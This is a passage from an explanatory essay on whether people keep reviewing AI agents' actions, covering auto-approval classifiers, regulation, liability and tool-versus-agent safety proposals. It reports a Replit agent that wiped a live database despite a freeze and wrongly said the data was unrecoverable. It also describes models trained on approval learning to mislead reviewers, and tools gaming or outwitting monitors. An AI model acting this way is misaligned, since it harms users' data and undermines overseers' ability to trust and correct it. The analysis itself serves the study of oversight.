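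The first option for accepting a plan is "Yes, and use auto mode". With one keypress, the user approves the plan and leaves the review of every later step to the classifier. The user has reviewed the plan much as Karnofsky hoped, but the agent carries it out and may have to improvise when something unexpected happens.

### How OpenAI and Snowflake handle approvals

OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, relies more on a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer in which it can edit project files and run commands but can't reach the internet. It needs approval only to go beyond that boundary. In April 2026 OpenAI introduced Auto-review, in which a separate AI agent can give that approval. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions by agents inside OpenAI:

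- 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval.
- Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720.
- It refused seven. In four of those cases Codex found a safer way to continue, and in three it stopped to ask the user.

A person would have had to make 720 decisions under manual approval and had to make three under Auto-review.

OpenAI's automated reviewer, Auto-review, approved about 99% of the requests it received. Anthropic takes a 97% approval rate among human reviewers as a sign of inattention. The requests weren't the same, but the comparison is another reason to judge reviewers by the share of improper requests they catch. In OpenAI's tests with artificial examples of agents overstepping their instructions, Auto-review refused about 90%.

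Trębacz and colleagues found that users at OpenAI also got around the prompts. A "sizable minority" had allowed every command that began with "python". The researchers also warn that people have misled Auto-review into approving things it shouldn't, that it never examines what happens inside the sandbox, and that a model hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look innocent.

OpenAI has been slower than Anthropic to make machine review the default for its customers. *权限*, OpenAI's guide to its permission settings, still recommended asking the user for most tasks in September 2026. Desktop app users had to turn on Auto-review in the settings before they could select it. OpenAI's own staff were already using Auto-review for most of their work in the desktop version of Codex in April.

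OpenAI has also made it less convenient to run Codex in its sandbox without approval prompts. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (Vaughan, 2026) describes the removal of `--full-auto`, an option that did this. The help text had never listed it, but people used it widely in their scripts because it was the easiest way to make the agent "just run". Users can still get the same result by choosing the settings themselves.

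Snowflake, which stores and analyses data for other companies, has a similar automatic mode in its programming agent, CoCo. A model compares each action with what the user asked for and what the agent has already done. If the model fails to answer, CoCo asks the user, whereas Claude Code blocks the action. Snowflake's *Permission modes* warns that the automatic mode "isn't a security boundary" and shouldn't be the only protection for sensitive systems. Snowflake's usual limits on who can read or change data still apply to the agent, whatever the model decides.

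All three companies offer a way to run an agent with few human approvals, and all three use a machine to review actions that a person would otherwise approve. This is milder than the outcome Tallinn and Gwern predicted, since the actions still get some review. But people are giving up the job of approving actions, which was supposed to distinguish a planning tool from an agent.

### A database deleted during a freeze

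Anthropic keeps an internal log of damage and near misses by its own agents. In one case, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches, or separate lines of work, from a shared code store. A better-documented accident happened in July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from Replit, which hosts software and helps people write it. He had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without his permission. By his account, it then ran a command that wiped the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It also told him, wrongly, that he couldn't get the data back.

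The agent faced no review except the one Lemkin had asked it to request. Replit's software didn't enforce the freeze, and the agent could reach the live database as easily as a test copy. A permission prompt might have saved the data, especially since Lemkin was already watching for unwanted changes. A technical barrier would have been more reliable, because it works even when nobody is paying attention.

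Claude Code's classifier now treats an instruction such as "don't push" as a reason to block matching actions. But Anthropic warns that the instruction can be lost when the program shortens a long conversation, and advises users who want a guarantee to write a fixed rule instead.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He said the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones and was working on a mode in which the agent could only discuss and plan.

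## What keeps people in the loop despite the cost?

Replit had a commercial reason to restrain its agent after the deletion, since few customers will pay for one that might erase their data. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think most firms have a similar reason. In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predict that people and organisations will mostly stay in control of advanced AI, and that controlling it will take up a growing share of people's jobs. They argue that badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth using, so firms would want control even if no law required it.

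They accept that companies often race to cut safety. Their examples include steamboats, mining and meatpacking, where companies could leave passengers, workers or customers to bear the cost of accidents. They argue that these races ended when regulation made the companies bear that cost. They also think safety can win customers, and point to driverless cars. Waymo was cautious and now leads the field, while Cruise and Uber took more risks and gave up their projects. The comparison is suggestive, but it covers only a handful of companies, and Waymo also started earlier and had Google's money.

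The other half of their case is that organisations change slowly. Factories took decades to benefit from electric motors because the gains came only after owners rebuilt them and reorganised the work. Their later Knight First Amendment Institute post, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, describes "speed limits" between a new AI capability and its economic impact. Somebody has to build a product, firms have to change how they work, and regulators may have to agree. Even *AI is not normal technology*, a critical reply to the essay, concedes that they are probably closer to right than wrong in doubting that the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035.

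Surveys support this up to a point. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports that in McKinsey's annual survey, 40% of respondents at organisations with revenues above $1 billion said they were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. More than three years after Auto-GPT, most firms still weren't using agents widely. But a firm that hasn't adopted AI has no AI recommendations to review, so slow adoption is weak evidence of whether firms keep their reviewers once they adopt it. New companies have no old routines to change, and may move faster than established rivals.

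Narayanan and Kapoor treat human approval of each action as one form of control among many, alongside monitoring, audits, automatic shut-offs and limits on what a system can reach. They don't claim that people will give that approval. An agent under only the other controls is no longer a planning tool, because no person reviews each action before the agent takes it. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore agree with Gwern that people will let tools execute their own recommendations, and still disagree with anyone who thinks people will lose control as a result.

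The idea of control in *AI as Normal Technology* may also be weaker than it sounds. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites an interview in which Narayanan seemed to describe chief executives being able to hand most or all of their big decisions to AI oracles. A chief executive who always followed the oracle would still be formally in charge, as Cigna's doctors were.

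### Do firms keep some decisions for people?

A quarterly survey of executives by the accounting and consulting firm KPMG provides evidence of restraint. *Autonomous AI Forces a Key Enterprise Architecture Choice* (Blake, 2026) reports that the share of technology companies barring autonomous AI decisions in some high-risk uses rose from 22% to 67% in one quarter, while the share deploying agents reached 100%.

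That jump probably doesn't reflect a real change in policy, because the figure was already 64% in KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey Technology Q1 2026*. If all three numbers are right, most of these companies dropped their bans in the spring and brought them back by the autumn, which is hard to believe. Chance is also an unlikely explanation. KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey Technology Q2 2026* had 100 respondents, and chance would rarely move a share by more than about 14 percentage points between two samples of that size. KPMG may have changed the question, or a different mix of people may have answered it. It is safer to say that about two-thirds of large US technology companies reported such a ban early in the year and again in the autumn.

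Across all industries, the share rose from 43% in KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey Q1 2026* to 49% in the third-quarter results on KPMG's website. The survey between these two, described in KPMG's *AI Investment and Agent Deployment Hold Steady Amid Growing Focus on Pragmatism* (2026), covered 204 leaders of US companies with revenues of at least $1 billion. If the other two were about as large, the six-point rise could easily be chance. The first-quarter figure for banks was much higher, according to KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey Banking Q1 2026*.

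| First quarter of 2026 | Bar autonomous decisions in some high-risk uses | A person validates outputs but doesn't oversee each action |
|---|---|---|
| All industries | 43% | 57% |
| Technology | 64% | 69% |
| Banking | 67% | 76% |

KPMG asked how companies would manage the risks of agents over the next 6 to 12 months, so some answers may describe plans rather than current practice. KPMG also counts a company that bars AI from one rare decision the same as one that bars it from fifty. The approach in the right-hand column, which is more popular in all three groups, is close to what programmers do when they let an agent run and then read its finished code.

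At the companies KPMG surveyed, the remaining human review seems to make little use of reviewers' own judgement. In its *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey Q2 2026*, KPMG asked leaders what causes their company to override an AI's output. The most common answer, at 47%, was a conflict with legal or regulatory requirements, and software could look for many of those conflicts. Only 29% named a difference between the AI's recommendation and their own business judgement, which is harder to replace. Among bankers, in KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey Banking Q2 2026*, the figure was 19%. Companies may also be short of people who could exercise that judgement, since 43% of the leaders in the wider survey named human oversight skills as one of their biggest difficulties in deploying agents.

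Other evidence on banks is less reassuring than their bans. According to American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, many banks are deploying agents in areas including loan underwriting. Sultan Meghji, a former chief innovation officer at the US agency that insures bank deposits, told the paper that an agent could take a bad action and then a thousand more in 20 seconds before anyone noticed. He compared the danger to the Knight Capital accident. The vendor Cognetryx describes a survey in which 7% of banks involved a person in every decision, 55% allowed agents limited autonomy under active human oversight, and 38% allowed more autonomy.

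The consulting firm EY (2026) found in September that companies' controls lagged behind their use of autonomous systems. In December, EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026) gave some support to Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that control pays. But well-run companies may have both better controls and bigger savings. EY and KPMG also both sell advice on controlling AI.

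None of these surveys measured a catch rate, but they suggest that many large firms are sorting decisions by risk, much as the review inequality implies they should, while using more agents overall. KPMG's figure for companies building, testing or deploying agents rose from 53% to 62% in the same quarter that the bans multiplied, by Blake's account.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

A firm can drop a voluntary ban as soon as it becomes expensive, but the EU's AI Act makes some human oversight compulsory for the systems it classes as high-risk, which include software for hiring, credit scoring and pricing health and life insurance. Article 14 requires the company that builds such a system to design it so that people can understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely too heavily on the system, which the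 article calls automation bias, particularly when the system makes recommendations for people to decide on. A separate article requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties would rule out some of the worst rubber-stamping, such as review by someone with no power to refuse. But they don't require reviewers to catch a minimum share of errors, and Skitka's experiment suggests that being aware of automation bias only partly corrects it.

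The word "oversight" adds to the uncertainty. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) separates control, which prevents failures or stops them as they happen, from oversight, which finds and corrects failures afterwards or sets the policies for doing so. A planning tool's user has control in this sense. Article 14 covers some of both and calls for measures in proportion to the risk. A company might therefore satisfy it for some systems with monitoring and a stop button, without anyone reviewing each recommendation.

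The Act is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although governments can exempt the police and border authorities. If each reviewer stops 90% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, the pair will stop 99%. If each stops only 13.6%, like the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment, the pair will stop about 25%.

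The duties in Article 14 depend on what a system is for, so they don't loosen when its error rate falls. That makes them more durable than a firm's own calculation, but they may also keep reviewers in place who have almost nothing left to catch and who stop looking.

A law that requires every firm to keep human review also removes the advantage of dropping it first. The two competing firms in the earlier example would both earn more under such a law, so they might ask for one themselves. This is the best reply to the claim that competition must end human review, and it works as long as the authorities enforce the law and the rivals all sell in the same market.

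But governments also compete. The duties for hiring, credit and similar uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also moved the duties for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The amendment was part of the Digital Omnibus package, but legislators finished it well ahead of the proposed change to Article 22 of the GDPR.

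The European Commission said it delayed the duty because the technical standards weren't ready, and it is reasonable not to enforce a duty before companies know how to meet it. But the Commission also promoted the package as a way to make European business more competitive. Firms now have 16 more months to organise their work without reviewers, and some will then have a reason to lobby against bringing them back. Article 14 largely doesn't cover the fields where automatic action has spread fastest, since writing software and trading shares are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

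### Who pays when an agent is wrong?

Companies have had little success in blaming their software. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a traveller, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline suggested to a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024 the tribunal disagreed and ordered Air Canada to pay him about C$812. Nearly every US state has a law that lets software make a binding contract for its owner, even if nobody reviewed what the software did. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed or used an AI from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously.

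Whether liability preserves real review depends on what the injured person has to prove. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm however careful it was, so a reviewer is worth keeping only if they prevent losses. New EU rules move in this direction from 9 December 2026. They treat software as a product, so its manufacturer is liable for injuries caused by a defect, without proof of negligence. Under a negligence rule, the company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. A signed approval can help show that it took such care, even if the reviewer barely examined the recommendation.

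Liability can also fall on the reviewer, and a company that expects its reviewers to take the blame has a reason to keep them whether or not they catch anything. In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, while the operator meant to watch the road was streaming a television show. Some months earlier, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. The US National Transportation Safety Board gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor supervision of its operators and its failure to deal with automation complacency among the contributing factors. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Uber did face other consequences. It settled with members of Herzberg's family, and in 2020 it sold its self-driving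 business.

Unlike the duties in Article 14, liability gives a company less reason to keep a reviewer as error rates fall. If an error costs the company $2,000, a reviewer catches 90% of errors and each review costs $5, the company saves money by dropping review and paying for the errors once the tool is wrong less than about 0.28% of the time. Liability is supposed to work this way, provided that the company can pay for all the harm it causes.

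Even full liability does not always stop competing firms from dropping review. The same two firms already paid the whole $2,000 cost of each error, and both still dropped it. With the same figures, each error would have to cost a firm more than about $2,730 before neither firm gained by dropping review first. A court would therefore have to award over a third more than the harm done, as it might with punitive damages.

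Insurers could strengthen the effect of liability because they see more accidents than any single client. If each client has a disaster once in ten years on average, an insurer with 1,000 clients sees about 100 a year. It could work out which kinds of review prevent losses long before its clients would, and charge less to firms that use them. It could also require clients, as a condition of the policy, to let it plant errors and measure what share they catch.

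At least some insurers would rather not cover the risks of AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional clauses that remove harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover. These exclusions leave the loss with the company that bought the policy, which gives a solvent company more reason to be careful. A company with little to lose may carry on as before, and the people it harms can't count on an insurer to pay them.

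### Advice software and medical devices

US medical law gives companies a direct incentive to sell planning tools instead of agents. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that advises doctors is not a medical device, and so avoids regulation by the FDA, if it meets these conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
2. It works with medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines.
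3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It is intended to let that professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The last condition nearly writes Karnofsky's idea of a tool into law. A company that removes the doctor, or hides the reasons for a recommendation, may have to pay for trials and wait for the FDA's permission. In guidance from 2022, the FDA said that doctors were more prone to automation bias, or over-relying on software, when the software gave a single answer or they had to use it in a hurry, and it treated such software as a device.

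But the condition applies to how the company designs the software, not to how doctors use it. A company can show its sources and evidence on every screen, and doctors can still accept the recommendations without reading any of it. Showing the evidence can even backfire if citations make a wrong answer more convincing, as Chanda and colleagues' results suggest.

This legal limit doesn't loosen automatically as software improves, but it can change. A company with a good enough product can pay to go through the process of getting it authorised to decide without a clinician, as the maker of LumineticsCore did. The FDA can also change the limit itself. In January 2026 it revised its guidance to say it didn't intend to enforce the device rules against advice software just for offering a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.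 This spares doctors a list padded with bad options, but it also brings back the single answer that the FDA had warned about in 2022.

Some rules protect the doctor's role more directly. Since January 2025, California has barred health insurers from letting software deny care as medically unnecessary. A licensed doctor or another qualified health professional must make that decision. No insurer in the state can lawfully gain an advantage by automating these denials first, and the requirement applies even if the software's error rate falls. But the law sets no minimum time for reading a file, so it may not prevent cursory reviews like those reported at Cigna, whose doctors were also licensed.

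### Should someone approve every action?

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 study of agents that requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It preferred to let people watch an agent and step in when it matters. That view suits Anthropic's business, but Green reached a similar conclusion about human review in general, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider approval of every decision a poor model of control.

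This view is probably right for routine actions. Requiring approval for every action would also use up the attention reviewers need for the few decisions that deserve it. Approving 300 actions at ten seconds each takes 50 minutes, enough time to spend ten minutes reading each of five important plans.

However, requiring a person to approve each action can protect people even when the reviewer isn't paying attention, because it slows the agent down. Meghji's runaway agent could take a thousand bad actions in 20 seconds. If someone had to approve each one, at five seconds a click, they would take about 83 minutes, which would give a colleague or customer time to notice the damage. A company can get the same benefit without a human reviewer by limiting how many actions an agent takes per minute or how much it spends in a day. The SEC's rule for brokers works similarly. A company under competitive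 pressure will be tempted to raise its own limits, just as it would be tempted to dismiss its reviewers, but a regulator can check a limit in a settings file far more easily than it can check whether a reviewer was paying attention.

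## Does an AI that only gives advice still make anyone safer?

Limits on how fast an agent acts or how much it spends protect people even if nobody reads its plans. A planning tool can act once somebody connects it to the execution step, which removes the feature that was supposed to make it safer than an agent with such limits. Its reviewers may also approve whatever it recommends. The tool's honesty depends on how developers build and train it, so it could in principle stay honest even if its plans were executed automatically and reviewed carelessly.

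### A plan to shorten hospital waits

Suppose 10,000 people are waiting for planned surgery at a hospital, and have waited 26 weeks on average. The director asks a planning tool how to bring the average below 18 weeks within the existing budget and without cancelling any operation already booked. The tool produces a 60-step plan. Most of the steps are sensible, such as starting operating sessions on time and reminding patients of their appointments, and together these would cut the average to 22 weeks.

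Step 41 achieves the rest of the reduction in the average wait by texting everyone who has waited more than 40 weeks to ask whether they still want surgery, and removing anyone who doesn't reply within 48 hours. This takes 1,500 people with an average wait of 45 weeks off the list, leaving 8,500 with an average wait of 17.9 weeks. Many of the 1,500 still need the operation but have changed their phone number or missed the message. This is edge instantiation, because nobody specified that removing untreated people from the list doesn't count as progress. The director's ban on cancelling operations doesn't protect them, because they have none booked.

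The tool also prints an accurate one-page summary that gives the predicted average wait and lists the ten most expensive steps. Step 41 isn't listed because it costs almost nothing.

A careful reviewer could still find the problem. At five minutes a step, the manager of the waiting list would need five hours to check the whole plan, so she starts with the summary. She doubts that the ten steps it lists could cut eight weeks from the average, and asks how much each of the plan's 60 steps contributes. Half the improvement comes from a step that treats nobody. She deletes it and learns that the hospital can get to about 22 weeks with the money it has. If the plan had spread the removals over a dozen small administrative changes, she might have missed them.

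If approval is a rubber stamp, the director looks at the predicted average and signs. The clerks who run the waiting list then have to carry out step 41, and one of them may point out that patients often change their phones. The hospital still has a chance to avoid the harm after the official review has failed, because the plan needs people to carry it out. But a clerk with a signed plan and a long queue may well carry out the step anyway.

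If software executes the plan, it sends the messages at 6 p.m. on Friday and removes the people who haven't replied at 6 p.m. on Sunday, before the booking office reopens. On Monday the average wait is below 18 weeks, so the plan appears to have worked to anyone who monitors that figure. The hospital may learn what happened only when patients ring to ask about their operations or arrive as emergencies. It can restore their names from a backup, but their treatment will already have been delayed by weeks.

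### What people notice while they carry out a plan

A real advantage of a tool that can't act is that the people who carry out its plans have a chance to object. In *Tools versus agents*, Armstrong imagined a plan that begins by killing Abdul, then Beatrice, then Claude. An agent could carry it out to the end, but people following it would become suspicious after a death or two and stop.

Armstrong didn't find this very reassuring. A tool that accurately predicts the results of its plans will give a low score to any plan that people would abandon halfway. Its top plans will therefore be ones people don't want to stop, or can't stop by the time they understand them, for example because a key step takes only a weekend.

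A tool can also gain the ability to act gradually. The hospital might let the software send text messages but leave changes to the waiting list to a clerk, so the 1,500 people would keep their places until a person removed them. LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio launched in 2025, describes agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and "affordances", meaning the actions a system can take, and treats each as a matter of degree. On this view, a planning tool has very few affordances, and every new connection adds some.

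### Why an honest summary is hard to specify

The director might ask the tool's designers for a summary that includes steps like number 41. Armstrong thought writing good summaries was "nearly the entirety of the problem". He expected the best plan for a very ambitious goal to be a long series of commands, emails and funding decisions whose purpose nobody could see from reading them, so people would have to judge the summary instead.

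Armstrong considered a rule under which a summary is good if people would later agree that it was. A plan could satisfy this rule by changing the people. In one of his examples, a plan summarised as "cure all humans" lobotomises everyone, so nobody objects afterwards. A more objective rule fails if whoever writes it forgets something that matters, much as a rule about listing expensive steps omits the patients. People also can't compare several summaries and choose the best, because they don't know what plan each one describes. They can test the tool on small problems and spot-check the results, which Armstrong thought better than nothing but "hardly weighty as a security measure".

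One commenter objected that Karnofsky probably had a more transparent and much less powerful tool in mind, and that people could use simpler AIs to help monitor it. The objection works well for the hospital, because its plan has 60 steps in ordinary language and somebody with five hours can read them all. Armstrong's worry applies to plans that are too long or too technical for that.

Yudkowsky looked at the same difficulty from the programmer's side. In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, he tried to translate "describe the consequences to the user" into something a program could calculate. The program would need a model of the user, and it would choose an explanation by predicting what the user would come to believe. The programmer then has to decide which explanations should score well:

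- **Explanations that make the user's beliefs accurate.** Yudkowsky borrowed a reader's example of a patient who asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool answers that he will soon die of it whatever he does. In despair, he takes his own life. The disease is gone, the cure cost nothing, and the report was accurate.
- **Explanations that lead to a good outcome.** The program may then state something false if the user's response would produce a result that it scores as good.
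- **Explanations the user can understand.** This rules out much of what makes a powerful tool valuable. The full reason for a chess program's move may be a search through billions of positions, and people can't confirm by reading a DNA sequence that it will produce a protein that cures cancer.

Yudkowsky's point was that somebody still has to turn the English phrase "just make suggestions" into a program that does what the phrase suggests. He didn't say that any of these failures was certain. Modern language models have changed the problem, because developers mostly use examples and feedback instead of a formula to teach them to explain things, so what the models learn depends on what the feedback rewards.

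### Ten tries at one reviewer

Even with a good summary, a reviewer will miss something eventually. If a reviewer catches 90% of bad plans and a tool submits ten bad ones, the chance that the reviewer stops all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, provided the outcomes are independent. The chance that at least one gets through is therefore 65%. For a catch rate c and n bad plans, it is 1 − cⁿ:

| Catch rate | 1 bad plan | 10 bad plans | 100 bad plans |
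|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% |
| 99% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |

A user can cause this by asking for another plan after each refusal. Suppose the hospital manager deletes step 41 and asks again for an average wait below 18 weeks. Honest steps can only reduce the average to 22 weeks, so any plan that reaches the target has to include a trick. The next plan might count each patient's wait from a later date, and the one after that might move difficult cases to another hospital's list. If she keeps asking until she approves a plan, she will approve one whose trick she missed.

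Ten real plans would rarely be independent. A manager who has found two tricks will be harder to fool because she will look for another, although she may also be getting tired. A tool that can predict her decisions is a much bigger problem. Suppose 100 bad plans score higher than the best honest one, and she would catch 90 of them. A tool that submits one at random gets it past her 10% of the time. A tool that can tell which ten she would miss succeeds every time, even though she would still catch 90% in a test with randomly chosen bad plans.

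In an April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Bengio described the same weakness in automated reviewers. If developers train an agent separately from its reviewer, and the agent learns from past refusals, it may find harmful actions that the reviewer wrongly allows. He called a fully adversarial contest of this kind "hopeless" for the reviewer, because no reviewer is perfect.

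The simplest defence is to limit the number of tries. If the tool has to stop after three refusals, the chance that a bad plan gets past the 90% reviewer falls from 65% to 27%. Anthropic's original design for auto mode had such a limit. Repeated refusals are also a sign that something is wrong with the tool or, as in the hospital, with the target.

### What a tool learns from approvals

A model can learn to exploit a reviewer's weaknesses during training, even if nobody asks it for another plan. Developers commonly show people a model's answers, record which ones they prefer, and adjust the model to produce more answers like those. The ratings measure how good an answer looks to the rater. In a 2017 experiment by OpenAI and DeepMind, people compared short videos of a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object,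 so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

The same could happen with plans. Suppose one plan in eight has a hidden flaw like step 41. Reviewers approve 80% of these plans but only 60% of the sound ones, because the flawed plans appear to offer better results. If each round of training makes a type of plan more common in proportion to its approval rate, the odds of a hidden flaw rise by a third each round. After ten rounds, about 72% of plans have one. The overall approval rate has also risen from 63% to 74%, which the developer could easily mistake for progress. This can happen without anyone programming the tool to deceive and without the tool intending to.

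The example assumes that reviewers prefer the flawed plans. If they approved sound plans more often, training would make the flaws rarer. Developers use approvals mainly because training on them also steers a model away from obviously bad plans.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that training a model on human approval can make its errors harder to spot. People had a few minutes to judge each answer, some from before the training and some from after. The training made people 24 percentage points more likely to accept wrong answers to questions about a text and 18 points more likely to accept wrong answers on programming tasks, but it didn't make the model better at either. These were short tasks with known answers, so the effect on long plans could be larger or smaller.

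Mitchell and colleagues are concerned that weak oversight could reinforce itself. If a tired user approves an agent's action without reading it and the developer uses that approval as training data, the next version could learn to do more of what tired users approve. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes training on approval as one of two main sources of goals that developers never intended. The other is imitation of people, who have goals of their own.

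Karnofsky's claim that a reporting system has no reason to deceive may therefore still be true of the program he sketched, but it doesn't automatically apply to a model that learned what to display from people's approval. Training the hospital's tool on the average wait instead of reviewers' approval wouldn't solve this, because step 41 would earn a high score there too.

### Oracles and AI services

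Defenders of AI that only gives advice have long known about many of these problems. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. They examined precautions such as physically isolating the oracle, restricting how it communicates, and resetting it between questions. A reset makes it harder for an oracle to pursue a scheme over many answers, but it wouldn't help with step 41, which is complete in a single answer.

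In *Tools versus agents*, Armstrong concluded that the oracle was a more sensible idea to study than Karnofsky's tool. But he acknowledged that agents were attractive, since he expected them to be much more useful for complex plans involving research and experiments. Resetting an oracle and restricting its communication would make agents more attractive still, because these measures make the oracle slower and less informative.

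Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a different arrangement in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected advanced AI to consist of many services, each with a limited task, such as translating a text, designing a component or developing another service. Together, these services could provide the benefits of very capable AI without a single general agent that pursues its own long-term goals.

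Drexler also addressed the worry about persuasive advice. If developers score an adviser on what actually happens, it does better when clients accept its advice, so it may learn to manipulate them. He suggested scoring the advice on what would happen if the client accepted it, so that persuading the client doesn't raise the score. In the hospital, this would remove any advantage from hiding step 41, but the step would stay in the plan because carrying it out would still reduce the average.

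Drexler thought a general agent would offer customers no compelling advantage over a good set of services. He didn't expect those services to only give advice, since driving a car is a service too. He and Gwern could therefore agree that computers will do much of the work themselves. The popularity of general-purpose programming agents counts against the idea that customers would be content with specialised services, though these agents still mostly work on tasks that users set.

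### LawZero's Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and twelve colleagues propose Scientist AI, an AI that makes honest predictions and has no goals. They want it to help researchers and to guard against agents "that might be created despite the risks involved", so they don't assume that everyone will stop building agents.

The system is built around a Predictor, which receives a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. Its training would differ from that of today's models in two main ways. First, the training data would separate "somebody claimed X" from "X is true". If a hospital manager writes that patients like text messages, the Predictor learns only that the manager wrote this, and has to estimate whether it is true as part of explaining why the manager wrote it. Second, the training would never reward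 a prediction for its effects on the world, including whether anyone liked it. LawZero calls this "consequence invariance". Approvals give a model an incentive to say what reviewers want to hear, and consequence invariance removes that incentive.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give a mathematical argument for the Predictor's safety. They prove that, under certain assumptions,

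probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

Possible Predictors are grouped by how well they meet the training objective, and R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group before training, when the network's settings are random. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a trillion and C were a thousand, the probability of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a billion.

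They expect R to be tiny because the harms they consider would require many false answers that fit together, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. They expect C to be small because nothing in the training rewards such a pattern. Both expectations rest on arguments rather than measurements, and LawZero has proposed experiments to test the assumptions.

The Predictor could help the hospital even if nobody read the plan. A program could query it for the probability that step 41 would remove at least 100 people who still need surgery, and block the step if that probability was too high. LawZero calls this use a guardrail. The guardrail could check every step this way before software carried it out, so honest predictions from a system that doesn't act might still protect people after human review had ended. Someone would still have to choose which harms to check for.

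However, the mathematical guarantee wouldn't cover this case, because a single honest mistake could let step 41 through. Bengio and colleagues explicitly exclude such mistakes from the guarantee, as well as deliberate misuse and the safety of agents built on the Predictor.

LawZero now wants to build such an agent. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that "what the world is demanding and building are these agents". He plans to ask the Predictor how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal and a safety goal, then use the answers to choose what to do. The result would resemble Karnofsky's sketch with Tallinn's loop attached. The interviewer, Robert Wiblin, recalled that people once criticised Scientist AI for being so easy to turn into an agent. In 2026 he said that the biggest practical objection to it had, until recently, been that it wasn't an agent.

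An agent could outwit its guardrail, so Bengio proposes making them parts of the same neural network and training them together. The training would keep the agent's plans out of areas where the guardrail's predictions are uncertain. He expects to extend the mathematical guarantees to this agent, but the argument LawZero published in July 2026 covers only the Predictor.

LawZero was founded to develop non-agentic AI, but within a year of its launch it was planning an agent. This is good evidence for the pressure that Tallinn and Gwern described, especially as LawZero is a nonprofit with no market share to defend. But it doesn't show that the pressure always removes the safeguards, since LawZero intends the agent to keep its guardrail.

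Bengio also blames competition for the risks AI companies take, and thinks they would adopt a safer method if it didn't make them fall behind. He expects training a Scientist AI to cost about as much as training an ordinary model of the same size. A company that used an equally capable Scientist AI to monitor its existing agent would need roughly twice the computing power, though he thinks a specialised guardrail could be smaller.

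According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero began with $40 million from philanthropic backers. In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to C$300 million more. Even so, Bengio has said that a competitive agent would need about as much computing power as the leading models, which he thought his nonprofit couldn't get. Critics doubt that Scientist AI can catch up in time to matter. LawZero plans to produce rougher versions sooner, but Bengio acknowledges that his mathematical guarantees probably won't apply to them.

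### Answers that a computer can check

For some questions, a computer can check whether an answer is correct instead of estimating whether it is safe. A formal proof is a mathematical argument in a language so precise that a program can test every step against fixed rules. Unless the checking program has a bug, it rejects every invalid proof, so a million bad attempts are no more likely to succeed than one. It doesn't matter whether the AI that wrote the proof is honest, or whether anyone can understand its summary. Removing the human who would have checked each line therefore reduces safety only a little, if at all.

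A commenter on *Tools versus agents* proposed a "Math Oracle" that would receive some axioms and a statement, try to prove or disprove the statement, and then return to its original state. Because it would know nothing about the outside world, it could hardly plan to change it. Another commenter replied that this ignorance would also limit its uses. Adding physics would make it far more valuable to engineers, but adding enough knowledge about people could eventually make it dangerous.

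People still have to make sure they ask for a proof of the right statement. Suppose a programmer asks for a sorting program and a proof that its output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, so the checker will accept the proof, which is another example of edge instantiation. The programmer also has to require that the output contain exactly the same items as the input. A correct answer can also do harm, for instance if it is the key to somebody else's encrypted messages.

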